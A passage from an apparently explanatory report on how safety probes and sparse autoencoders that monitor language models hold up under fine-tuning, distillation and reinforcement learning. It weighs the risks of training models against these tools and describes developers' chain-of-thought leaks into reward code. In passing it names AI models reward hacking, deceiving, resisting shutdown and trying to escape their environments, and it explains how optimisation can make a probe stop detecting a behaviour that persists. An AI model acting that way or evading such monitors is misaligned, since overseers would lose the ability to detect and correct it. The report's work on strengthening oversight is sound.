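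The rate of large drops also varied by task, from 57% of cases for personal information to 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for XSTest. The personal-information probes were the weakest before tuning, and one of the three LoRA datasets trained the models on that kind of text. Duan also suggests that a model may store such a narrow property in low-variance directions, which tuning can displace more easily.

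Recall often fell more than the small change in AUC suggested. For harmful requests, median AUC fell by 0.024, while median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by ten points. For high-stakes situations, median AUC fell by 0.014 and median recall at the same rate fell by twelve points.

The updated models still contained most of the information, though. Duan fitted new probes to them in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

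### A rotated direction and a working probe

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, started instead from four base models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos trained a probe on each with XSTest and applied it unchanged to two successors: the developer's own chat model and the model DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The distilled models have a tuning fraction of about 0.05%.

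Tsatsos measured how far the models had moved by comparing their safety directions, each of which runs from a model's average activation on safe prompts to its average on unsafe ones. Distillation turned this direction by 30 to 35 degrees and chat tuning by 17 to 34 degrees. Yet the probes' AUC on XSTest, 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

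Some of this follows from how AUC works. Suppose the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width for the two classes. The separation $d'$ is the gap between the two centres divided by that width:

$$d' = \frac{w^\top \delta}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}, \qquad \mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $w$ is the probe's direction, $\delta$ is the vector between the class averages, $\Sigma$ describes the spread of activations within a class, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If activations within each class spread equally in all directions, opening a 30-degree angle between $w$ and $\delta$ shrinks the gap between the class averages along $w$ to 87% of its original size and leaves the spread unchanged. An AUC of 0.95 then falls only to 0.92.

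Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so their clouds aren't round. If tuning turns both clouds towards a direction in which prompts barely vary, the spread along $w$ shrinks by about the same factor as the gap, and $d'$ hardly changes. Similarly, a card with two separate shapes drawn on it looks narrower when tilted, but the shapes don't start to overlap.

The measurements on the distilled models fit this explanation. The old probes kept 88–98% of the separation that newly fitted probes achieved, more than the 82–86% expected if the clouds were round. On the chat models, two of the four probes kept more than expected for round clouds and two kept less, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

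The angle a probe direction turns through during tuning is a poor warning sign. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels that had nothing to do with safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation turned most of them by similar amounts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe direction in OLMo models had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.83 between the base and post-trained versions, which is an angle of 34 to 44 degrees. After supervised fine-tuning the direction hardly moved again, with a cosine of at least 0.998 between later stages. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports larger turns, up to about 90 degrees, when a developer trains the model against the probe.

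A probe transferred from the base model can also keep its AUC and still do worse than one fitted to the tuned model. The newly fitted probes had AUCs 0.006 to 0.033 higher, because the tuned models separated the two classes slightly better than the base models had.

### Probes on relative representations

Probes did much worse on the same XSTest task in a third experiment. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The AUC of ordinary probes fell by 0.08 to 0.10 on the smaller model and by 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger one.

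Bakker and Louizos wanted to test a different kind of probe. They choose a few hundred anchor texts $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and describe each activation by its angles to the anchors' activations:

$$r(x) = \big[\,\angle(x, a_1),\ \dots,\ \angle(x, a_k)\,\big]$$

The probe is a linear classifier on the model's activations. The global version uses activations from several layers, joined into one vector. Global probes lost only 3 to 4 points on the 3B model and about 1 point or less on the 7B model.

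The advantage of these probes probably comes from combining six layers, so that a large change in one of them matters less, rather than from using angles. When Bakker and Louizos used angles at a single layer, the probes for the 7B model lost 7 to 13 points, more than ordinary probes did. Rotating all activations alike preserves their angles to the anchors only if the anchors rotate too, and these probes used anchor activations recorded before the fine-tuning. Recording them again on the tuned model didn't reliably help. Testing an ordinary probe on the same six layers would show whether the anchors add anything.

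### Why the results differ

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on 16 public model updates, mostly from base to chat models or from one chat model to its successor. In 18 combinations of update and dataset, AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

| Study | Tuning | Task | Tokens read | Change in AUC |
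|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | LoRA on chat models | Four tasks | Last prompt token | −0.05 or worse in 43% of cases |
| Bakker and Louizos | LoRA or QLoRA on up to 512 refusals | XSTest | Probably the last prompt token | −0.05 to −0.10 on average |
| Tsatsos | Distillation, chat tuning | XSTest | Average of the last eight | −0.011 to +0.027 |
| Shire and Kim | Chat tuning, new releases | Harmful requests | Average over the prompt | Within 0.006 |

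The task explains part of the disagreement. Duan found a large drop in only 8% of XSTest cases, and even if all of those came from fine-tuning, the rate among fine-tuned models would be 12%. So the two studies are fairly close on XSTest, which Tsatsos also used. But Bakker and Louizos saw clear losses on XSTest too, and Shire and Kim found almost no change on WildGuardMix, while Duan found large drops in 36% of cases on harmful requests taken from it.

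Layer choice seems to matter less. Duan weighted six layers equally, while Tsatsos picked a good one, as a developer would. But when Tsatsos tried a simple classifier at every layer, the worst loss was 0.030. Shire and Kim checked 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, and only two met either of Duan's criteria for failure.

The choice of token is a more likely explanation for the difference. Both studies with stable probes averaged over several tokens, while Duan read only the last one. In a chat prompt, the last token belongs to the conversation template. Training on refusals changes what the model is about to write, so it could easily move the activation at this token more than those at other tokens. Duan found a larger drop when probes read the response (0.082) than when they read the prompt (0.030), though in only 12 cases. Averaging over the prompt on the same fine-tuned models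 would test this explanation directly.

The kind of tuning probably also matters. Chat tuning and distillation use hundreds of thousands of examples on many subjects, whereas the results showing fragility come from small, narrower datasets. The amount of compute can't explain the pattern. Tuning on 256 refusals would give a tuning fraction below 0.00002%, even with 1,000 tokens per example and ten passes, while the R1 distillation had a fraction over 3,000 times as large and did less harm.

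The same training can also lower probe performance much more on one model than on another. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on synthetic documents that described hidden behaviours and invented companies, then used old truth probes to separate real entities from fictional ones. AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B. Part of the fall on Qwen may reflect a real change in the model, which had begun to treat made-up entities as real. But Llama's answers changed in a similar way, with little fall in AUC.

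Some ways of fitting a probe may make it more fragile. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between models from different families and compared logistic regression with a simpler probe whose direction is the difference between the class averages. After the move, the simpler probe reached 0.97 on XSTest and the logistic one 0.91. Logistic regression can put large weights on directions in which activations vary little, so a small error in those directions changes the probe's output a lot. Choosing the regularisation strength by accuracy on the old model makes this worse, because it tends to select too little regularisation. The same problem could arise when tuning moves activations slightly, but Tsatsos used ordinary logistic regression and the probes still transferred.

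### A good ranking with a broken threshold

A deployed probe can stop working even if its AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts and kept it fixed. On one dataset, moving from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version lowered AUC only from 0.917 to 0.911 but raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, the monitor with a million conversations a day would raise about 150,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

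A probe can also flag too few prompts after a model update. Between two releases of Mistral's chat model, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, and its false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value. AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, so a developer watching only AUC would have seen no problem.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests that started from base models. In nine later tests, all but one of which started from models already tuned for chat, it doubled in two and halved in one. The two groups also used different data and prompt formats, so the difference can't be attributed to the kind of update alone. In the OLMo-2 models, which allow a cleaner comparison, the rate rose almost sixfold with supervised fine-tuning and then by only about 5% in each of the two later stages. A developer who can wait until after supervised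 fine-tuning to fit a probe will probably have less to repair.

A developer can easily repair the threshold by running 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and moving the threshold so that it flags 1% of them again. In the nine tests that started from base models, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts must all be benign, because the ten highest scores set the threshold. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with high-scoring harmful prompts, the reset probes flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

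### Frozen and refitted probes under reinforcement learning

Most of these updates involved supervised training, but Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through GRPO on coding problems. Their prompts paired several names with tasks, added distracting text and then asked which task went with one of the names. The probe had to identify that task from the activation at the last token.

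A probe fitted before reinforcement learning fell from 86.4% to 71.4% accuracy, while one refitted at each checkpoint fell to 79.2%. Refitting recovered about half of the 15-point loss, far less than the 98% in Duan's fine-tuned models. These accuracies are for a question with many possible answers, so they can't be compared directly with AUC.

The other half of the loss suggests that the information itself became harder to read. The model's own accuracy with ten pairs in the prompt also fell, from 59% to 51% over 2,400 training steps. Such a decline is plausible for a model whose reward depended only on code. But the evidence is weak because it comes from one training run, another measurement in the same study showed no clear trend in refitted probes, and some of the data behind the figures isn't public.

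A probe can also keep working when reinforcement learning drastically changes the model's behaviour. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic puzzles and rewarded it for claiming that a statement could be derived, even without a proof. Under some reward settings, the model learned to make this claim almost every time. On the easier version of the puzzles, a linear probe fitted before the training still distinguished derivable statements from the others. The reward depended on the model's answers, not on the probe's output.

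Tsatsos also tested four models trained only with reinforcement learning, and their probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. The training had barely changed the models' activations, with cosines of at least 0.9998, so these results are weak evidence about longer runs.

### Realigning activations without labels

If tuning has moved a property to a new direction, the developer can try to map the new activations back to where the old probe expects them. This needs text but no labels:

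1. She collects prompts that she won't use for testing.
2. She runs each prompt through the old model and the new one, and records both activations, $x_i$ and $x'_i$, at the probe's layer.
3. She fits a matrix $A$ that turns new activations into old ones as closely as possible, by minimising $\sum_i \lVert A x'_i - x_i \rVert^2$.
4. She applies the old probe to $A x'$ in place of $x'$.

Applying $A$ to the tuned model's activations $x'$ adds no computation when the probe is running, because $w^\top (A x') = (A^\top w)^\top x'$. Multiplying the old weights $w$ by $A^\top$ once gives a new probe that applies directly to $x'$.

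One version allows only rotations and reflections, which prevents the map from stretching or shrinking anything. After subtracting the averages, she adds up the products of the paired activations and takes a singular value decomposition,

$$\sum_i x_i\, x_i'^\top = U S V^\top,$$

and the best rotation is $A = UV^\top$. This is called the orthogonal Procrustes method. If she saved the old activations, she doesn't need to keep the old model. For 1,000 prompts at one layer of Qwen3-8B, they take up about 8 megabytes.

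Duan tried realignment on 216 cases. Of these, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. Random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes worse, so the result depended on matching the right activations.

The definition of a repair was lenient. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUC or ended above 0.70, so one that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would count under any map that kept it above 0.70. The actual scores were much higher than this definition required. For personal information, the best realigned probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and for harmful requests they slightly exceeded the original 0.951.

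It isn't clear which kind of map is best. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), tools for reading activations fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. A flexible linear map fitted to about 7,000 pairs restored them in all nine tests, while rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. But Alpman and Altun found that rotation gave better probes than flexible maps when moving probes between model families. The flexible maps matched the activations better, but they shrank some directions more than others and distorted the one the probe needed. A developer who still has labelled prompts can try both and keep whichever scores higher.

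She should also reset the threshold after realigning the probe. In all 27 of Shire and Kim's tests with flexible maps, the false-positive rate ended up more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target. With rotations, this happened in 13 of 27. If a newly fitted probe also fails on the new model, realignment can't help, because the old probe has nothing to realign to.

### What a refit costs

If the developer kept the labelled prompts, refitting the probe is simpler than realigning it. Alpman and Altun, who study ways to avoid retraining, say refitting takes few resources and is usually preferable when the original texts are available. Realignment is for when a company has deleted the texts, can't share them for privacy reasons, or bought the probe from someone else.

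To refit, she runs the prompts through the new model once and records the activations. Reading a token takes $2N$ operations. For 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens and a model with 8 billion parameters, that is

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (1{,}000 \times 200) = 3.2 \times 10^{15}$$

operations. An H100 chip running at 30% of its peak speed would need about 11 seconds. At \$3 an hour, that costs about one cent. Loading the model would take longer. The same pass gives activations for every layer, and fitting a linear probe to them takes seconds on an ordinary computer. If the probe reads answers, the model has to write them first. With 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, at 5% of peak speed, that adds about five minutes and 25 cents.

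Labels cost far more than compute. If a person takes a minute to label each prompt and earns \$30 an hour, each label costs 50 cents. The table uses that label cost. Its compute costs cover only running the model on the prompts, and it leaves out validation.

| Repair | What it needs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | 1,000 stored benign prompts | 1 cent |
| Realign the activations | 1,000 unlabelled prompts and their old activations | 1 cent |
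| Refit on the old labels | The original 1,000 prompts and labels | 1 cent |
| Fit a small correction | 20 to 60 new labels | \$10 to \$30 |
| Refit on new labels | 1,000 new labels | \$500 |

Duan's sequence of repairs also starts with realignment, then moves to recalibrating scores, adding a few new labels and finally full retraining. Since realignment was always enough, the benchmark doesn't show when the later steps become necessary.

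Avoiding new labels may save less work than it seems. Alpman and Altun moved probes between model families and compared them with new probes trained on a handful of labels. The moved probe matched a new one trained on at most 4 labels on XSTest, about 20 on two other tasks, and 57 on predicting the difficulty of mathematics problems. Realigning a probe between versions of one model should work better than moving it between families, but a few dozen labels take little work to collect.

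Training a probe on new labels after tuning can also make it more accurate than it was before. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested truth probes on OLMo 3 models and found lower error after post-training at every number of labels. Adding labels alone has limits, though, since a probe trained on a million labels still had an error of 0.111 on the 7B base model.

Old labels stay valid after tuning if they describe only the prompt. The developer in the running example can therefore reuse her labels for every version, because they mark whether a prompt requests help with a cyberattack. But a label such as "the model changed its answer to please the user" describes one model's behaviour. When Alpman and Altun labelled different models' responses to the same prompts for this kind of flattery, the labels agreed only weakly across models. A probe for such behaviour needs new labels after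 any tuning that might have changed it.

Developers need to validate the probe in every case, and this takes more data than many would expect. If the true false-positive rate is 1%, a test on 1,000 benign prompts will usually give a rate between 0.4% and 1.6%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. Measuring a recall of 80% to within three percentage points takes about 700 harmful prompts. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a developer would have to search about 7 million conversations to find that many.

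Most teams would write test prompts or borrow them from a benchmark instead, but results on these prompts can be misleading. When Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest, the same probe on the same base model caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) reports a similar problem with a probe for errors in tool calls, which kept an AUC of 0.982 on the next checkpoint of its model but reached only 0.770 on a different dataset. A refitted probe could therefore pass a test drawn from one benchmark and still fail on real traffic.

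Duan also trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before the update. When only 30% of the probes could be checked, choosing them with this model caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than choosing them with a simple table of past averages. The prediction saves little money on a probe whose labels are still valid, because re-scoring the old prompts costs a cent. It could save much more on behavioural probes, where each check may require hundreds of new labels.

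## The assumption that no one trains the model against the tools

Refitting a probe takes little work after ordinary tuning, but it may not be enough if the developer used the probe's score to train the model. In almost all the experiments so far, researchers fitted a tool, trained the model for some other purpose and then tested the tool, so nothing in the training specifically rewarded changing what the tool reads. SAEPO is the main exception, because it used an SAE to help decide which tokens got credit. The other results apply to a real model only if its developer also kept the tools out of training.

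### Direct optimisation, selection and incidental pressure

Direct optimisation means putting the tool's reading into the loss or reward. Suppose the developer has a second probe, which detects deception in the model's answers, and she subtracts its score from the reward. Training then favours any change that lowers the score. The reward is the same whether the model becomes more honest or stays as deceptive as before but the probe no longer detects it.

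Her cyberattack probe would be a poor target for such training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a model has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it. Training that lowered the probe's score could make the model worse at telling which requests to refuse.

Selecting models by their probe scores is a less obvious way of training against the probe, because the scores never enter the loss. The developer might train ten versions with different settings and release the one with the lowest deception score. If scores follow a bell curve across runs, the lowest of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of 100 about 2.5. If half the variance between runs comes from the probe's errors and half from real differences in honesty, about half of the apparent improvement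 comes from those errors.

Picking one run out of ten provides only about 3.3 bits of information, so selection is much weaker than a loss that adjusts the weights at every step. But the tuning fraction leaves out discarded runs, so two models with the same fraction could have gone through very different amounts of selection.

Developers do discard training because of what they see in it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed signs of reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task properly) in the model's output, such as notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. If they had seen the signs in a probe's readings instead, the same decision would have selected for weights that score well on the probe.

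Incidental pressure comes from a training objective that is unrelated to the tool but changes what the tool reads. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can change how it represents them, which can affect any probe that detects them. The tests on ordinary tuning already include this kind of pressure. In Shire and Kim's test on Mistral-7B, for example, chat tuning raised a frozen probe's false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. If the scores of benign prompts follow a bell curve whose width stayed the same, the curve shifted by about 1.3 standard deviations.

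### Why results from ordinary tuning don't carry over

A simple calculation shows how much difference aiming could make. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries, as in Qwen3-8B, and tuning adds a drift vector $\Delta$ that is equally likely to point in any direction. The probe reads a single direction $w$, scaled to length 1. On average, each of 4,096 perpendicular directions gets an equal share of the drift's squared length, so the typical shift in the probe's score is

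$$|w^\top \Delta| \approx \frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert}{64}.$$

Drift aimed straight along $w$ shifts the score by its full length. It can therefore be 64 times shorter and have the same effect.

How much less compute aimed training needs depends on how drift builds up. If every training step pushes in the same direction, the length of the drift grows in proportion to compute, and aimed training needs 64 times less. If successive steps point in unrelated directions, the length grows as the square root of compute, and aimed training needs $64^2$, or 4,096, times less. For example, if ordinary tuning broke a probe at a tuning fraction of 10%, aimed training would break it at about 0.17% in the first case and 0.003% in the second. The R1 distillation's tuning fraction, about 0.05%, is between these two values.

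Real drift is larger in some directions than others, though. Narrow fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector to every activation, and a LoRA correction can act in only a few directions. If ordinary drift spreads evenly over 100 directions that include the probe's direction, the factor of 64 falls to 10. If they don't include it, ordinary tuning hardly moves the score, and aiming the tuning at the probe makes far more difference. The smaller factor seems more likely for safety probes, because chat tuning deliberately changes how models respond to harmful requests.

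The ratio may not be constant. Aimed steps tend to add up, while the steps of ordinary tuning partly cancel, so the gap in compute could widen as the required shift grows. The calculation also ignores the side effects of lowering the probe score. If the model needs the same direction for its task, its performance suffers, and if a KL penalty holds the model near its starting point, the penalty grows. If aimed training moves every score by the same amount, a new threshold repairs the probe.

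For an SAE, the factor of 64 applies to the score of one feature. Unexplained variance depends on drift in every direction the dictionary can't express, so aiming the drift affects it much less.

So the calculation shows that surviving ordinary tuning is poor evidence that a tool would survive direct optimisation against it, though it can't give the fraction at which the tool would break. In experiments on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that a fixed probe failed early as a training signal. When the probe was refitted during training, it kept working, and a fresh probe could still read the property.

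### The case for keeping the tools out of training

Many safety researchers want to reserve interpretability as an independent test of a finished model. Behaviour alone can't settle whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model would also give reassuring answers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei hopes developers will eventually be able to give a model a "brain scan" that reveals a tendency to lie or seek power. A clean scan would be much weaker evidence if they had trained the model to produce one.

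Some opponents call training on interpretability readings "the most forbidden technique". They expect it to damage the readings more than it improves the model, and the damage would be hard to notice because the readings would still look fine.

Even a developer who follows this rule can weaken the test. Amodei compares a developer using these tools to a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see how the treatment is going. A developer who keeps changing the training until the tools' results look good is selecting on those results, even though they never enter the loss.

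### Nanda's case for research

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, shares the concern about losing the test but argues that researchers should study the technique. Some of what developers want from a model is hard to specify through its outputs, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not only because it detects that someone is watching. Internal readings might let developers train for that directly.

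Nanda also thinks critics apply a double standard. All training pushes a model towards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and developers accept this when the stand-in is a score for the model's answers. Whether a score for its activations is more dangerous depends on facts nobody has established. It is also unclear how much there is to lose, since Nanda doesn't yet trust any lie detector and regards the use of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards as experimental.

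This defence covers research but not using the technique on frontier models now, and some of the critics object only to the latter. One of them said the real complaint was that Goodfire, an interpretability company, seemed to be planning to charge frontier developers for help with training on model internals. Nanda agreed that this would be a bad plan but doubted that it was Goodfire's main one. They still disagree about whether successful research would lead developers to adopt the technique before anyone knew how to preserve the test.

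Nanda worried that repeatedly refitting a probe during training could be worse for oversight than using a fixed one, because it might produce a model that no probe can easily read. The experiments on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters suggest otherwise, since new probes still worked after training. But the experiments covered only harmfulness and honesty, and involved much less training than a frontier model gets.

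### Which is easier to change, the behaviour or the reading?

Others reject a general rule and ask whether the features a tool relies on are more robust to optimisation than the misbehaviour it detects. Training tends to improve the objective in the easiest way. If the behaviour is easier to change than the tool's reading, the behaviour should change and the tool should keep working.

A habit that doesn't help the model succeed should be easy to train away. Resistance to being shut down could be much harder to remove if it follows from the model's other goals, such as finishing a task, which the model can't do once it is shut down. Training against a simple probe for this resistance might well change the probe's reading without removing the resistance.

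Similarly, Nanda argues that an intervention in training only needs to be harder to get round than the desired behaviour is to learn. It doesn't have to withstand every possible change to the model.

This view is plausible, but developers can do little with it, because they would need to compare the two costs before training and no one can reliably measure either. It also implies that training on readings is riskiest for misbehaviour that helps the model earn reward, such as reward hacking. Developers have a strong reason to use the tools on this kind of misbehaviour.

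### Goodfire's programme

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (Goodfire, 2026) gives the example of maths answers written in pirate talk. A model trained on them gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. An SAE can show that the same training step strengthens both kinds of feature, and Goodfire would like developers to be able to keep the improvement in maths without the pirate talk.

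Goodfire accepts that training against a probe in simple ways ruins the probe. Its guiding principle is to avoid opposing what the model learns from the data, because training usually bypasses such obstacles. In its work on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), Goodfire used a probe to supply rewards over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and it could still detect hallucinations in the trained model with that probe.

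That is little training by frontier standards. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, 5 billion tokens of reinforcement learning would be a tuning fraction of about 0.04%, compared with more than 9% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

In later work by the company that covers more cases, Fel and colleagues trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on several tasks. Some were language models that flattered users or cheated on their rewards. In most settings, a refitted linear probe could still detect the behaviour they had trained against. They leave open whether other kinds of failure appear at larger scales.

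To keep an independent test, Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Tools used in training have to be cheap because they run at every step, while a test before deployment can be slow and thorough. SAEs might serve for training, for example, and activation oracles for testing. (An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.)

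Training with some tools and testing with others works only if damage to the first set doesn't spread to the second. Goodfire admits that its most successful tools are based on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. SAEs and linear probes, for instance, both represent concepts as directions in activation space, so a developer who trained with an SAE and tested with a linear probe would have a weak check.

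Goodfire also lists drift among the hardest problems for its programme, because a developer who uses old feature labels to steer training may encourage or suppress the wrong thing. The developer would have to refit and relabel the tools repeatedly during the run instead of once at the end.

These results make it hard to argue that training on a probe's score always destroys oversight. But they don't cover the case that worries critics most, a model that successfully deceives people. Refitting a probe requires correctly labelled examples, and people would label some of that model's deceptive answers as honest. Researchers in these experiments didn't have this problem, because they chose the behaviour in advance and had other ways of recognising it.

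### How hard would it be to add probes to frontier training?

Nanda thinks frontier developers are unlikely to use these tools in training in the near future, partly because it would be "a massive pain" to change their highly optimised training software. Others disputed the difficulty, arguing that in reinforcement learning a developer only has to run a probe on the activations and include its score in the reward. One estimated that the change would take a few days.

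Nanda conceded this version would be only "fairly annoying". The developer would have to run the probe while the model generates answers, or pass the finished answers through the model again. A second pass adds $2N$ operations per token to the usual $8N$, or 25%, by the counts used earlier. Nanda also argued that developers have good reason to avoid complicating a process that is very expensive to break, and that regularly refitting the probe during a run would be much more awkward. The critics thought refitting would be manageable too, because developers already add many kinds of feedback to post-training and a probe uses very little memory or compute.

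Nanda later added that a reward model with a linear output is basically a probe on the last layer of a language model. Developers have trained against such reward models before, and Nanda took this as a sign that the software change is feasible and that this kind of training had not seriously harmed interpretability. The comparison is imperfect because a reward model usually uses its own activations, which don't change as the trained model changes.

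The critics seem to have the stronger argument, at least for a fixed probe. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind both described production-ready probes that month. These probes need almost no extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed while writing its answer. A company that can run probes for customers could probably also run them on training samples, so software limitations are unlikely to keep probes out of training for long if a developer wants to use them.

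### What developers say they do

In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that it doesn't train against "activations-based monitoring" or against chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. It lists two exceptions, both involving chains of thought. Anthropic had used filters with access to the chains of thought on some fine-tuning data, and a technical error had exposed them to the code that calculates rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

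The rule doesn't exclude selection. Anthropic acknowledges that findings from its monitors and audits indirectly affect training, and it has a procedure for limiting this effect. Staff treat the monitors and audits as a test set and don't consult them repeatedly while developing a fix. When a monitor reveals a problem, they build a separate, simple test that recreates it, and they take the training data for the fix from a source separate from both the monitor and the test.

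This should stop staff from trying one fix after another until a monitor no longer detects the problem. Some selection remains, because staff would presumably try another fix if the monitor still detected the problem in the next model. SAEs are part of this process. When Anthropic developed Claude Opus 4.7, it used SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking to pick training transcripts for review.

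A monitor can also influence training without contributing to the reward directly. After several security incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic built a classifier that ends a test when a model tries to break out of its environment. In training, an ended task would probably earn no reward, so the model could learn to avoid triggering the classifier. Anthropic modified the training version to avoid creating that incentive.

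### Whether a stated rule is enough

A company can break its own rule without noticing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that the error in Mythos Preview's training also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 also had a separate, smaller leak. Chains of thought were also exposed to oversight during the training of Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether it wanted to prevent this.

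Redwood Research estimates that a few hours of work, such as reading 100 random inputs to the reward code, would have been enough to notice the larger error. If that error affected 8% of episodes, a random sample of 100 would miss it only about once in 4,000 tries. The smaller leak affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same sample would have at most a 1% chance of including an affected episode.

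Anthropic later traced the leaks to several misconfigurations. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and added technical safeguards. The problem may not be over. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's August figures of 5.1% of episodes affected for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for the later models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic added that it had found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

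Probe or SAE readings are probably less likely than a chain of thought to leak into the reward by accident. The chain of thought is part of the transcript that goes to the reward code unless someone removes it, whereas a developer has to compute an activation reading on purpose. That protection will weaken if companies start storing probe scores alongside transcripts.

Redwood Research credits OpenAI with apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of training, and says it has heard that staff there put a lot of continuing effort into this. This is encouraging, but how a company treats chains of thought doesn't show how it treats activation readings.

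Outsiders can check only part of this, because access to a company's documents doesn't help much with faults the company hasn't found. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 using an unredacted copy and other materials, and found the evidence generally clear. But the larger chain-of-thought error had also affected that model, and Anthropic didn't report it until April, the month after METR published its review.

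The public gets less information than METR did, because Anthropic redacted parts of its account of how it avoids overfitting to its own evaluations. Anthropic may still be more open than its competitors on some points. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic disclosed more about accidental training on test data than OpenAI and Google did in the system cards it compared.

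A stronger check would test the reward code itself. Redwood Research suggests changing only the chain of thought in a random sample of transcripts and seeing whether the reward changes. An auditor could do the same with stored probe scores. This would detect direct optimisation, but detecting selection among runs would also require records of which runs the developer discarded and why.

If the developer in the running example fits her own probe to someone else's finished model, nobody can have trained that model against her probe, although they may have used a similar one. She can also fit a reserve probe to different examples and never use it to choose checkpoints or fixes. If scores on her team's working probes keep improving while scores on the reserve probe don't, the team has probably been choosing checkpoints or fixes that score well because of the working probes' mistakes.

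## What a sparse autoencoder costs to build

Refitting a probe costs about a cent in compute. Training an SAE on the same layer costs thousands of times as much, but for a 7-billion-parameter model that is only about \$50, or 0.02% of the cost of pretraining. The total cost also includes storing activations, labelling the features and checking the result, and at ordinary sizes labelling probably costs the most. Training cost becomes a serious problem only when the goal is a feature for every concept the model represents.

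### Compute per token

To train an SAE, the developer runs text through the model, collects the activations at one layer and trains the dictionary on them. For each token this takes about

$$C_{\text{token}} = 2N + 12dm$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, $d$ the number of entries in an activation and $m$ the number of features. The first term is the model's forward pass. The second comes from the SAE's two matrices, which have $dm$ weights each. At the usual six operations per weight, training them costs $12dm$.

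Google's figures for its first large suite of SAEs let us check the second term. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reports that one training step for an SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, at 50.8% of the chips' peak speed. Each step used 4,096 activations. If these came from Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 entries, the formula gives 52% of peak speed.

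Building an SAE can take less compute than the formula gives, for two reasons. The forward pass can stop at the layer the SAE reads, which halves the first term for a middle layer. Most of the arithmetic in the second term can also skip features that are zero, and all but a few dozen are zero on any given token. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips them everywhere except in the encoder's forward pass, which has to score every feature to find the largest. This reduces the second term by at most a factor of six, from $12dm$ to about $2dm$.

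### A 7-billion-parameter example

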